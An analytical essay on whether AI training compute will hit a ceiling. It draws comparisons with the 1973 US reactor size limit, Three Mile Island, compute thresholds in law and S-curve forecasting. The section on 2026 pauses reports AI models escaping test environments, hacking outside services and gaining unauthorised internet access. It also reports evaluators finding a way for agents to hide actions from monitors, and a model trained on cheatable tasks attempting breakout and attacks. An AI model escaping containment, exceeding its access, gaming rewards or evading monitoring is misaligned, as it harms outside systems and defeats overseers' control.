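Grok 4's training run was still the largest known in Epoch AI's September 2026 overview, fourteen months after the model's release. Epoch AI's November dashboard lists the largest data centre but no largest training run. Developers had either stopped training larger models or stopped publishing enough information for outsiders to measure them.

Non-disclosure certainly explains part of the gap. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss Astra's size and architecture and gave only the number of GPUs. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has had limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. Its estimate that training compute grows 5x a year covers the whole period since 2020, so a recent change would have little effect on it, especially if the newest models are missing from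 the data.

A complete pause is unlikely, because Astra probably used more compute than Grok 4. At 40 percent utilisation, OpenAI's run would have reached Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. Other developers may have trained models of similar size. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The estimate assumes that each company used 300 megawatts of chips for three months at 40 percent utilisation. It is a calculation of what the companies could have done, with no direct evidence about either run.

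Slower growth is more plausible than a pause. From Grok 4 to Astra, the estimates imply growth of 1.5x to 3.3x a year, compared with 5x earlier. A larger unannounced run, or a longer training period for Astra than Infobae reported, would raise this range. You's 2025 prediction that no developer would complete a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027 suggests that he already expected growth to slow while companies built new data centres.

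Those data centres are easier to observe than the training runs inside them. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate, it could train Grok 4 in about five weeks. He expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. Three months at that rate would be enough for a single run of about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, or 28 times Grok 4. If sites of this size are operating and developers still describe their largest runs as using about 100,000 GPUs, a shortage of chips will no longer be a good explanation for the lack of growth.

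## Limits set by regulation and by accidents

A regulator or an accident can prevent a larger training run even when a developer has the chips and customers for it. In 1973, American regulators capped the size of new nuclear reactors. AI developers face no such cap, but accidents in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to halt parts of their training.

### The reactor size limit of 1973

On 5 March 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, announced a size limit for all new plants it accepted for licensing review. *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (AEC, 1973) set the limit at 3,800 MW of thermal power, the heat a reactor's core produces. That is enough to generate roughly 1,300 MW of electricity. The largest designs had just reached that size, so the limit prevented larger ones.

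The Atomic Energy Commission (1973) explained its reasons in a revised guide that December. Reactor designs had grown from about 600 MW of electricity in 1965 to slightly above 1,300 MW in 1973, or 10 percent a year. Each increase brought design changes that the Commission's staff had to review, while applications were also rising fast. Constant changes in size made it hard to standardise designs. Operating experience was also limited, because the first plants of 1,100 MW were only then starting up. Utilities were applying to build reactors larger than any they had operated, much as they had bought steam turbines in the 1960s before they had experience with machines of that size. If growth had continued at 10 percent a year, the largest design would have reached about 2,300 MW by 1979.

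The Commission applied the limit through the construction permit. An applicant had to state its reactor's planned power level, and the Commission would not review a plant above the limit. The Commission's regulatory guides were only advisory, but a utility could not lawfully build without the permit. The Commission allowed 2 percent for errors in measuring power, so applicants analysed accidents at up to 3,876 MW. When analysing radiation beyond the site, they could assume up to 4,100 MW, because turbines often had spare capacity.

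The Commission meant the limit to be temporary. It would not accept applications for larger plants until at least 1 January 1979, would give two years' notice before it did, and would first examine how the existing large plants had performed. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did not withdraw the guide until 2007. By then, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2007), the industry had gained substantial experience with large plants, and the staff had already approved both new designs and operating reactors above 3,800 MW. The NRC has licensed the second unit at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to run at 4,016 MW, 6 percent above the old limit.

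The limit probably had little effect on how large reactors eventually became. It did not apply in the Soviet Union or China, yet Ignalina reached only 1,500 MW of electricity in 1984 and Taishan only about 1,660 MW in 2018. Taishan is 28 percent larger than the biggest American designs of 1973, and the industry had previously grown by about that much in two and a half years. American coal units also stopped growing in 1972, at 1,300 MW, although no law limited their size. The comparison with other countries is imperfect because many of them based their reactors on American designs, but the Soviet Union did not, and its reactors stopped growing at a similar size.

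The limit may have prevented some larger orders in its first few years. After that, utilities had little reason to challenge it, because they were ordering almost no reactors of any size.

### Three Mile Island and the cost of delay

Reactor licensing in the United States had already slowed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case, about a plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to review the environmental effects of each reactor. The Commission reorganised its regulatory staff and hired more people to handle the work. American utilities still ordered a record 41 reactors in 1973, but only two in 1978.

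On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the second unit of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Reactor orders had already collapsed before the accident, probably because of slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates, which also discouraged utilities from buying large coal units. But the accident helped keep orders from recovering, and utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades after it.

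The damaged reactor could produce about 900 MW of electricity, well within the size limit, and had been in commercial operation for only three months. A valve, confusing instruments and poor training caused the failure, so a cap on size could not have prevented it. The NRC therefore ordered changes to control rooms, equipment and operator training, and issued no new operating licences for about a year. The changes applied to reactors of all sizes, and utilities had to make many of them in plants already half built.

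Delay was expensive even when it required no extra concrete or steel. If a utility spends money evenly over *T* years and pays interest at a continuous rate *r*, interest multiplies the cost of the finished plant by

(*e*^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*).

| Construction time | Multiplier at 5 percent interest | Multiplier at 10 percent interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.17 | 1.37 |
| 12 years | 1.37 | 1.93 |

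Doubling a reactor's construction time from six to twelve years raises its final cost by 17 percent when interest is 5 percent, and by 41 percent when it is 10 percent. This makes it difficult to say how much of the growth in reactor costs regulation caused. If regulation caused the whole delay, the same rules would add 17 percent to the cost in a decade of low interest rates and 41 percent in the late 1970s. Poor management and shortages of skilled workers could also delay a plant, and a utility that had to rebuild part of it might face all of these problems at once.

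An accident can stop a technology's growth without anyone choosing a maximum size, by making each new unit slower and more expensive to build, so that buyers decide against it. For AI, the equivalent would be safety work that adds so much time or compute to a large training run that the developer prefers a smaller one.

### What a limit on training compute would need

The reactor limit was easy to enforce because inspectors could measure thermal power, utilities needed a permit before they could build, and four companies supplied nearly all American reactors. The possible harm also grew with size, because a core that produces more heat contains more radioactive material. Training runs meet some of these conditions better than others.

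Compute can be measured in principle, but estimates so far are much less precise. Outside estimates for GPT-6 Astra range from 0.8 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 2.5, compared with the 2 percent margin for a reactor. A regulator with access to the developer's records could measure compute far more precisely, but it would have to decide what to count. A small model may have learned from text that a large one wrote, or a developer may add months of reinforcement learning to a model it trained earlier. If the regulator counted only the final run, a developer could stay under the limit by moving compute to other stages.

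Permits would be harder to arrange for training runs than for reactors. A reactor has one use, takes years to build and stays in one place, so the regulator could refuse it before the utility had spent most of the money. A training run can begin on chips already used to serve customers, so regulators would need to know how a developer was using its chips as well as how many it had.

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies above 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning.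 Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

A developer that performs these duties can train as large a model as it likes. The thresholds are also far below the scale of frontier models. GPT-4 took twice the European threshold in training compute in 2023, and Grok 4 took 50 times the European threshold and five times California's. The Atomic Energy Commission instead set its limit at the size of the largest designs of the day, so any larger design would have exceeded it.

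The condition AI meets best is having few builders. Five developers each had the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and few other organisations could train a model of Astra's size. But a national limit would matter more to these developers than it did to reactor owners, because they compete directly with foreign models. An American utility did not lose customers when a foreign one built a larger reactor. A limit on one country's developers would also be hard to justify if developers elsewhere could soon offer the same capability.

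### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The companies themselves decided on the pauses of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). On 20 July OpenAI shut down the system of software containers it used for training, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

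OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company would first run smaller training jobs and evaluations to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour. The Atomic Energy Commission reasoned similarly in 1973, when it wanted experience with existing reactors before considering larger ones. But the Commission waited at least five years, while OpenAI waited less than six weeks. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so size alone did not decide which work could resume.

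OpenAI was also delaying Astra under its own safety framework. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, and the framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. The government did not order the delay. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI informed the administration voluntarily. The release began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

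Anthropic became the second leading developer to disclose a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside company's test setup mistakenly gave them internet access. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions. Anthropic responded by pausing some cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of scored tasks on which a model practises.

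OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The table shows what each pause covered and what happened next.

| Developer | What stopped | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Run restarted |
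| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Abandoned | GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November |

The October date comes from a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to safety concerns. OpenAI abandoned the release after it had a model to test, so the decision saved little or no training compute. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the next version at prices 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra's. By mid-November, users had a newer flagship than the one OpenAI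 had withheld.

### Delay or a smaller run?

None of these announcements set a maximum size for future runs. Their effect on scale was at most a delay, which is simple to estimate. If training compute normally grows by a factor *G* each year, a delay of *d* days leaves the largest run at any later date smaller by a factor of

*G*^(*d*/365).

If OpenAI's largest run lost the whole 39 days from 20 July to 28 August, then with growth of 5x a year the flagship would be 16 percent smaller on a given date than it would otherwise have been. With growth of 2x a year, it would be 7 percent smaller. An 11-day pause at the faster rate would make it 5 percent smaller. These figures may be too high, because companies kept building data centres in the meantime, and a run that starts six weeks late can use the chips that arrived during the delay.

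Repeated pauses would matter more. OpenAI's largest run might have lost about 50 days in 2026, including the September pause. If a developer lost that many days every year, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 4x. The largest run would still grow more than a thousandfold in five years if the money and chips were available.

More incidents seem likely. After the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and they found software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had corrected the weaknesses affecting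 its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Safety work can also reduce what a developer gets from the same chips. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that the monitors need about 20 percent as much compute as the inference they watch. A cluster of fixed size that ran only this inference and its monitors could complete 1/1.2, or 83 percent, of its former work. That loss equals about six weeks of growth at 5x a year, and it occurs once unless monitoring comes to need a larger share of compute. The actual share varies between workloads, and ordinary pre-training, in which the model uses no tools, should need much less monitoring.

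Human review may be a tighter constraint than compute. In spring 2026 Anthropic was creating new training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged the suspicious ones, but people had to decide what to do about each. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month from April and rebuilt the system. Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Some contained tasks a model could not complete, and others let it earn a high score by cheating.

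Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its environment and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment does not show how often such attacks would succeed. The results still suggest that developers cannot safely speed up training by skipping checks for ways to cheat. Ten times as much reinforcement learning may require many more good environments, each of which takes some work to verify.

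Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Like the control-room changes after Three Mile Island, these measures slow the development of large systems without forbidding them. So far they cost little compared with a data centre, and developers spread that cost over several models.

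Competition may keep the pauses short. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time", however long that is, to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees developers will take that time. Anthropic wants governments and companies to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to slow down together to avoid a race to the bottom.

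The NRC could act quickly in 1979 because it already licensed every American reactor. After a serious AI accident, most governments would first have to pass a law or find an existing power to use. The developer would probably respond first, as happened in 2026, and it would also decide when to resume.

### Limits on data-centre sites

Local governments and electricity companies can already refuse a data centre project before anyone builds it, a power AI regulators lack. Residents near proposed sites commonly object to noise, water use and the prospect of higher electricity bills.

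Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, sets conditions for electricity users seeking new connections of 75 MW or more. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they are seeking a similar connection elsewhere in the state, since duplicate requests make demand look larger than it is. Grid operators can require new data centres to cut their use or switch to backup generators in an emergency. Like the compute thresholds, the 75 MW threshold imposes duties but does not cap size. An emergency cut could interrupt a training run, but the developer would resume from its last checkpoint.

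Whether refusals limit the largest training run depends on how large a site the run needs. If 400,000 of Nvidia's newer GPUs draw about 1.2 gigawatts, as Infobae reported, Astra's 100,000 drew about 300 megawatts. A developer with several campuses could lose one and still train a model of that size. But if power for the largest run keeps growing 2.2x a year, it will reach 1.2 gigawatts by the middle of 2028, and far fewer sites will be large enough.

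Local opposition to data centers is still unlikely to cap the size of training runs, because a developer can build elsewhere or split a run between sites. Widespread opposition would slow growth, though. It would also limit the chips available to serve ordinary users, so a developer short of sites would have to choose between serving them and training its next flagship model. Utilities had no such choice when reactors were limited, because a utility could not make one reactor larger by using less power elsewhere.

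### A fixed limit and better algorithms

Better algorithms are the biggest problem for a limit on training compute, because they let a training run of fixed size produce a more capable model each year. A limit on reactor size doesn't have this problem, since a core producing 3,800 MW of heat contains roughly as much radioactive material today as it would have in 1973. The table shows how a cap at Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would weaken, using Epoch AI's central estimate of algorithmic progress and both ends of its range. Each entry is the compute needed to match the best model allowed under the cap using methods from the cap's first year.

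| Years after the cap | Algorithms improve 2x a year | 3x a year | 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^27 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^28 |
| 4 | 8 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^28 | 6.5 × 10^29 |

A cap might slow progress, since researchers would have fewer chances to test new methods at large scale. But at the central rate, a capability that needed ten times the permitted compute would come within the limit in about two years.

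A regulator could lower the cap each year to offset algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved 3x a year, keeping capability constant would require cutting the cap from 5 × 10^26 to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP over four years, which is less than a third of GPT-4's training compute. If chip performance per dollar kept improving 1.49x a year, a run at that cap would then cost little more than $1 million. Thousands of organisations could afford one, so the regulator would have to oversee thousands of potential builders instead of a few.

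The case for a limit is that the largest models still tend to reach new capabilities first. On 1 September 2026, for example, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capabilities, a level at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, with the same cyber rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High for its ability to improve AI systems, while Sol was still below that level.

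The cheaper model was therefore only 11 weeks behind in cybersecurity, at least by release date. If OpenAI developed Sol independently of Astra, a cap that blocked Astra would have delayed this capability by less than three months. If OpenAI used Astra to train Sol, the cap would have delayed both, perhaps by much longer. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so Sol's lower price is only indirect evidence that its training run was smaller.

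A temporary limit could still be useful if others used the time well. Software companies could repair flaws before more attackers had the tools to find them, and developers could test their safeguards on existing models. But the regulator would have to examine what smaller models could do as well as how much compute the largest one used. The FAA now proposes a similar change for supersonic aircraft, which it would judge by their sonic boom instead of their speed.

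## How often such a ceiling lasts

Some of the ceilings described so far have lasted for half a century. Coal units are about as large as they were in 1972, and current airliners fly no faster than the Boeing 707. Other technologies stopped growing for a decade or two and then started again. Charlie Wilson and N. Li each fitted S-shaped curves to the histories of many machines to find out whether there is a general pattern.

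### One curve for many technologies

Wilson collected data on oil refineries, power plants, wind turbines, solar panels, airliners, helicopters, cars, compact fluorescent lamps and mobile phones. The analysis describes growth with a logistic curve:

*y* = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *y* is the size of the largest unit in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling, and *t*₀ is the year when *y* reaches half of *K*. At first *y* grows exponentially at a continuous rate of *b* a year. Growth then slows as *y* approaches *K*.

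The usual measure of duration is the time a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. The curve reaches 10 percent when *e*^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)) equals 9, and 90 percent when it equals 1/9. These points lie ln 9 / *b* years before and after *t*₀, so the time between them is

2 ln 9 / *b* = ln 81 / *b*.

If *b* is 0.15 a year, for example, the rise takes 4.39/0.15, or about 29 years. Because the curve is symmetrical, it takes the same time to go from 1 to 50 percent.

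The table gives Wilson's results for the markets where each technology began. The last column follows from the formula.

| Technology | 10–90% time, largest units | 10–90% time, average units | Early growth of largest units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear units | 11 years | 18 years | 49% a year |
| Jet airliners, by engine power | 19 years | 38 years | 26% a year |
| Natural-gas units | 41 years | 64 years | 11% a year |

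In *Size matters*, Li (2008) studied electricity generators of different fuels and types and found that, in the United States, the largest generators of each type came within 10 percent of their maximum size before the total capacity of that type levelled off. In *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, Wilson (2012) similarly found that an industry may grow fastest up to 20 years after its units get larger. If AI followed this order, the largest training run would stop growing well before the industry did.

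Li presents the regularities in such curves as empirical laws that can predict future development. But Wilson uses the curves only to describe the past, and warns that the results cannot predict how any particular technology will grow.

### Many small units before large ones

Engineers usually built many small machines before they built large ones. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, measures this early phase from the first commercial unit to the first with a tenth of the eventual maximum capacity. The phase took 50 years and more than 775 units for coal power, and about 40 years and 3,500 units for hydropower. Growth could be quick afterward. The Danish company Vestas increased the capacity of its largest wind turbines from 0.7 MW to 3 MW between 1997 and 2002.

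Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands tried to build large wind turbines early, and none of them established an industry as durable as Denmark's, which started small. Nuclear power also scaled up quickly, after about 10 years and 25 units. The rapid increase in reactor size made plants more complex, which raised their costs and contributed to the industry's slowdown in the late 1970s.

These comparisons support a cautious approach to size, but nobody can use them to tell how far along a technology is while it is still growing, because the early phase ends at a tenth of the maximum and the maximum is unknown until growth has stopped.

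Wilson also finds that machines grow in size faster when larger ones are clearly cheaper per unit of output and when most customers want the same thing. Reactors fit both conditions, so the average reactor grew almost as quickly as the largest. Gas turbines serve buyers with very different needs, from factories to national grids, and most stayed small while the largest grew. AI models also serve many kinds of users, so the typical model may stay much smaller than the largest even if the largest keeps growing.

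### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

A forecaster would most like to know *K*, but *K* has almost no effect on the early part of the curve. Long before *t*₀, the logistic formula is approximately

*y* ≈ *K* *e*^(*b*(*t* − *t*₀)).

A curve with a ceiling ten times as high and a midpoint ln 10 / *b* years later has the same early values. The table compares two such curves with *b* = 0.15. One has a ceiling of 1,000 MW and a midpoint in year 40, and the other has a ceiling of 10,000 MW and a midpoint about 15 years later.

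| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 MW | Ceiling of 10,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 MW | 2.5 MW |
| 10 | 11 MW | 11 MW |
| 20 | 47 MW | 50 MW |
| 30 | 182 MW | 218 MW |
| 40 | 500 MW | 909 MW |
| 60 | 953 MW | 6,676 MW |
| 80 | 998 MW | 9,758 MW |

After 20 years, both technologies have grown about twentyfold, and the 4 percent difference between them would be hidden by ordinary measurement error. Even after 30 years they differ by only a fifth.

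In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), a logistic model fitted the data very well, but the range of possible ceilings was extremely wide when the data covered only the early and middle periods. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the estimated ceiling is right.

*Forecasting* (2020) describes a study in which Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis used 35,000 curves fitted to simulated data to measure how uncertainty in the estimated ceiling, *K*, depends on the stage of growth. With measurement errors of 5 percent and data reaching 60 percent of the ceiling, the 95 percent uncertainty in *K* is about 8 percent either way. It rises rapidly when the data stop before the midpoint, and some forecasters trust no estimate made that early. Fitted curves also tend to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data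 make this bias worse.

These calculations assume that growth is logistic. *Growth dynamics of energy technologies* (Wilson, 2010) lists other S-shaped curves, including the Gompertz curve, whose yearly increase peaks when size reaches 37 percent of the ceiling, compared with 50 percent for the logistic curve. A forecaster who knew that the yearly increase had just peaked would still have to choose between ceilings of 2 and 2.7 times the current size.

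The first people to adopt a technology can also differ from those who follow, as *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out. If they do, early sales contain no information about the eventual size of the market, and choosing a simpler curve would not add any.

### What happened after the curves ended

Wilson's method left out technologies that were still growing exponentially, because total capacity had to fit the logistic curve closely and reach at least 60 percent of the estimated ceiling. Solar panels failed this test everywhere, and wind power passed only in Denmark. The rule helps make estimates of *K* reliable, but it leaves only technologies that had already begun to slow. For the largest units, Wilson sometimes fitted the curve to only the record-setting machines that gave the best fit, so the smoothness of the curves is partly a result of the method.

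A technology can also go through several S-curves, one after another. American electrification had nearly levelled off by the Second World War, after electricity replaced gaslight and watermills, but televisions and air conditioners then started another period of growth. Gas-fired generating capacity levelled off in the late 1970s, when American rules restricted the use of gas for electricity, but companies were building gas plants rapidly again a decade later.

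Some of the ceilings that Wilson fitted are now old enough to check.

| What the curve described | Data end | Fitted ceiling | Later development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coal units in rich countries | 2000 | About 1,000 MW | Large new German units have reached about 1,100 MW |
| Largest coal units in Asia | 2000 | About 800 MW | China regularly builds units of 1,000–1,240 MW |
| Average new wind turbine in Denmark | 2008 | 1.8 MW | An offshore farm completed in 2021 uses 8.4 MW turbines |
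| Total wind capacity in Denmark | 2008 | About 3,560 MW | About 7,000 MW by 2022 |

Of the four ceilings, only the first has roughly held. The four cases are not a random sample, and Wilson had warned that turbines were still growing and that offshore wind could start a second phase in Denmark. Even so, Danish wind capacity met the strict statistical conditions and then doubled. The curve described the onshore market well but could not account for the offshore market, which barely existed at the time.

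Percentage growth can slow without a ceiling being near. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, found that wind and solar power stop accelerating when they supply only about 3 percent of a country's electricity. They then grow at a fairly steady pace for a long time, with bursts and slowdowns. If a country adds 1,000 MW every year, its capacity grows by 10 percent when it has 10,000 MW and by 5 percent when it has 20,000 MW. Someone fitting a logistic curve could mistake this decline for the approach to a ceiling.

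### Why training compute gives no usable ceiling

Training compute has grown roughly 10,000-fold since the start of 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP that year, and estimates for GPT-6 Astra are 2,600 to 6,500 times higher. The largest language models at the start of 2020 were several times smaller than GPT-3, which accounts for the rest of the increase. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives about the same factor for the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

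When we fit a curve, the uncertainty in *K* depends on how close the technology is to its ceiling. We can't infer that from how much it has already grown, even when the rise is this large. The largest steam units grew 260-fold between 1905 and 1972 and then almost stopped. AI training runs passed 260-fold growth years ago and kept growing.

Only a slowdown can reveal the ceiling of a logistic curve. Its growth rate at any moment is

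*b*(1 − *y*/*K*).

If training compute began by growing 5x a year, *b* is ln 5, or 1.61, and growth slows as follows.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth at that point |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9x a year |
| 10% | 4.3x a year |
| 20% | 3.6x a year |
| 50% | 2.2x a year |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4x to 6x a year. That range is too wide to distinguish a ceiling at ten times the size of today's largest run from one at a thousand times, or from no ceiling at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that continued growth of 5x a year would make the largest runs about 3,000 times bigger by 2030, whereas the lower ceiling would limit them to ten times today's size.

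Recent models suggest slower growth, and a forecaster could try to estimate a ceiling from it, but the result depends on the assumed starting rate and on Astra's compute. A logistic curve that starts at 5x a year and passes through the estimates for GPT-4.5 and Astra has a ceiling of 1 × 10^27 FLOP if Astra is at the bottom of its estimated range and 5 × 10^27 if it is at the top. With a starting rate of 4x, the upper figure becomes 1.8 × 10^28. At 3.7x, Astra's upper estimate shows no slowdown, so the curve has no ceiling.

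Engineering limits also don't easily explain the lower of these ceilings, since the largest existing site could support a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. Developers may have been waiting for new data centres, and fitting a curve to their last few models would make that wait look like the start of a permanent slowdown.

Scenarios that do not assume an S-curve vary at least as much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates from twelve models released since 2012 that training compute grows about 3.5x a year, and puts the largest runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its three scenarios for 2035 range from 10^31.4 to 10^35.5 FLOP, a factor of more than 10,000.

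If training compute follows a logistic curve, the ceiling could arrive with little warning. At *b* = 1.61, the rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 2.7 years, compared with 11 years for nuclear units. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so a developer could order one while growth still looked normal and finish it when the largest training runs had almost stopped growing.

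### Clock speed and the move to parallel chips

A ceiling can last for decades and still matter less and less, as happened with processor speed. A processor's internal clock sets the pace of its work. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 million cycles per second (5 MHz) in 1978, and the fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in November 2004, an increase of about 29 percent a year. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, an increase of only 2–3 percent a year.

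The limit was heat. The power that a chip uses for switching is approximately proportional to

voltage² × clock speed.

Until the early 2000s, each generation of smaller transistors could work at a lower voltage, so engineers could raise the clock speed without making the chip much hotter. Then the transistors became so small that lowering the voltage further made them leak too much current when switched off. If voltage has to rise in proportion to clock speed, power grows with the cube of speed, so doubling the speed takes eight times as much power.

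Two processors at the original speed can do the same work for only twice the power, if the work can be divided between them. Chip makers therefore put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Nvidia's H100 has 16,896 small cores and runs at less than 2 GHz, about half the speed of the fastest Pentium 4. It can still perform tens of thousands of times as many arithmetic operations per second, though at lower precision.

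Parallel chips bypassed the ceiling only for work that can be split into tasks that run at the same time. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, adding cores can't make the whole program more than ten times faster. Computer graphics splits easily, and so does most of the arithmetic in neural networks, which later gave the same chips a much larger market. Programs that don't split well have gained far less since 2004.

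### Rockets and supercomputers, which needed new buyers

The thrust of the most powerful rockets stayed about the same for longer. NASA's Saturn V Moon rocket first flew in November 1967 with about 7.5 million pounds of thrust. The Soviet N1 was more powerful, but all four of its launches failed. No clearly more powerful rocket reached orbit until NASA's Space Launch System in November 2022, with 8.8 million pounds. SpaceX's Starship, which first flew in April 2023, has more than twice the thrust of Saturn V.

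Saturn V had one buyer and essentially one purpose. It flew only 13 times, and NASA lost nearly the whole rocket on each launch. After the Moon landings, NASA had too few heavy payloads to justify the cost. SpaceX can use a very large rocket to launch its own communications satellites, and it designed both stages of Starship to fly repeatedly. Starship uses 33 engines, each with about a third of the thrust of one of Saturn V's five. As with coal stations, the whole system grew after its largest component had stopped growing.

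Starship has passed the old ceiling in thrust, but that does not prove the larger rocket is economical. Through its eleventh test flight, in October 2025, it had carried only dummy satellites and stayed just short of a full orbit. Concorde also flew long before anyone knew how few airlines would buy it.

Publicly funded supercomputers reached a ceiling in power use while their performance kept improving. Japan's K computer, the world's fastest in 2011, drew about 13 MW. El Capitan, an American government machine that became the fastest in 2024, drew about 30 MW. Power rose 2.3-fold in those 13 years while performance on the standard test rose about 166-fold, nearly all of it from getting more computation out of each watt.

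The US Department of Energy aimed to limit power use to about 20 MW when it planned its first machines capable of 10^18 operations per second. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that draws 30 MW all year uses about $26 million of electricity a year, on top of a purchase price of several hundred million dollars. A laboratory cannot recover that money by selling the results.

AI companies built systems much larger than public supercomputers without needing a new kind of chip. They bought similar chips in much larger numbers. The training run for Grok 3 drew an estimated 110 MW, and by 2026 the largest AI sites were approaching a gigawatt, more than 30 times the power of the supercomputer El Capitan. Public supercomputers still draw tens of megawatts, so a 2015 forecast that the largest computers would stay at that level would have been correct for government laboratories but far too low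 for AI companies.

### Data-centre electricity and a new use

The electricity used by all data centres is a total, so it behaves more like household lighting than like a single flagship system. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that worldwide use grew only 6 percent between 2010 and 2018, from 194 TWh to 205 TWh, while the amount of computing work grew 6.5-fold. Electricity per unit of work must therefore have fallen by 84 percent, or about 20 percent a year.

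Part of this improvement could happen only once. Companies moved work from half-empty servers in their own buildings to busy ones in large cloud data centres, which also needed less electricity for cooling. A data centre that uses as much power for cooling and other overheads as for computing can halve its consumption by eliminating the overheads, but one whose overheads are a tenth of its computing load can save only 9 percent.

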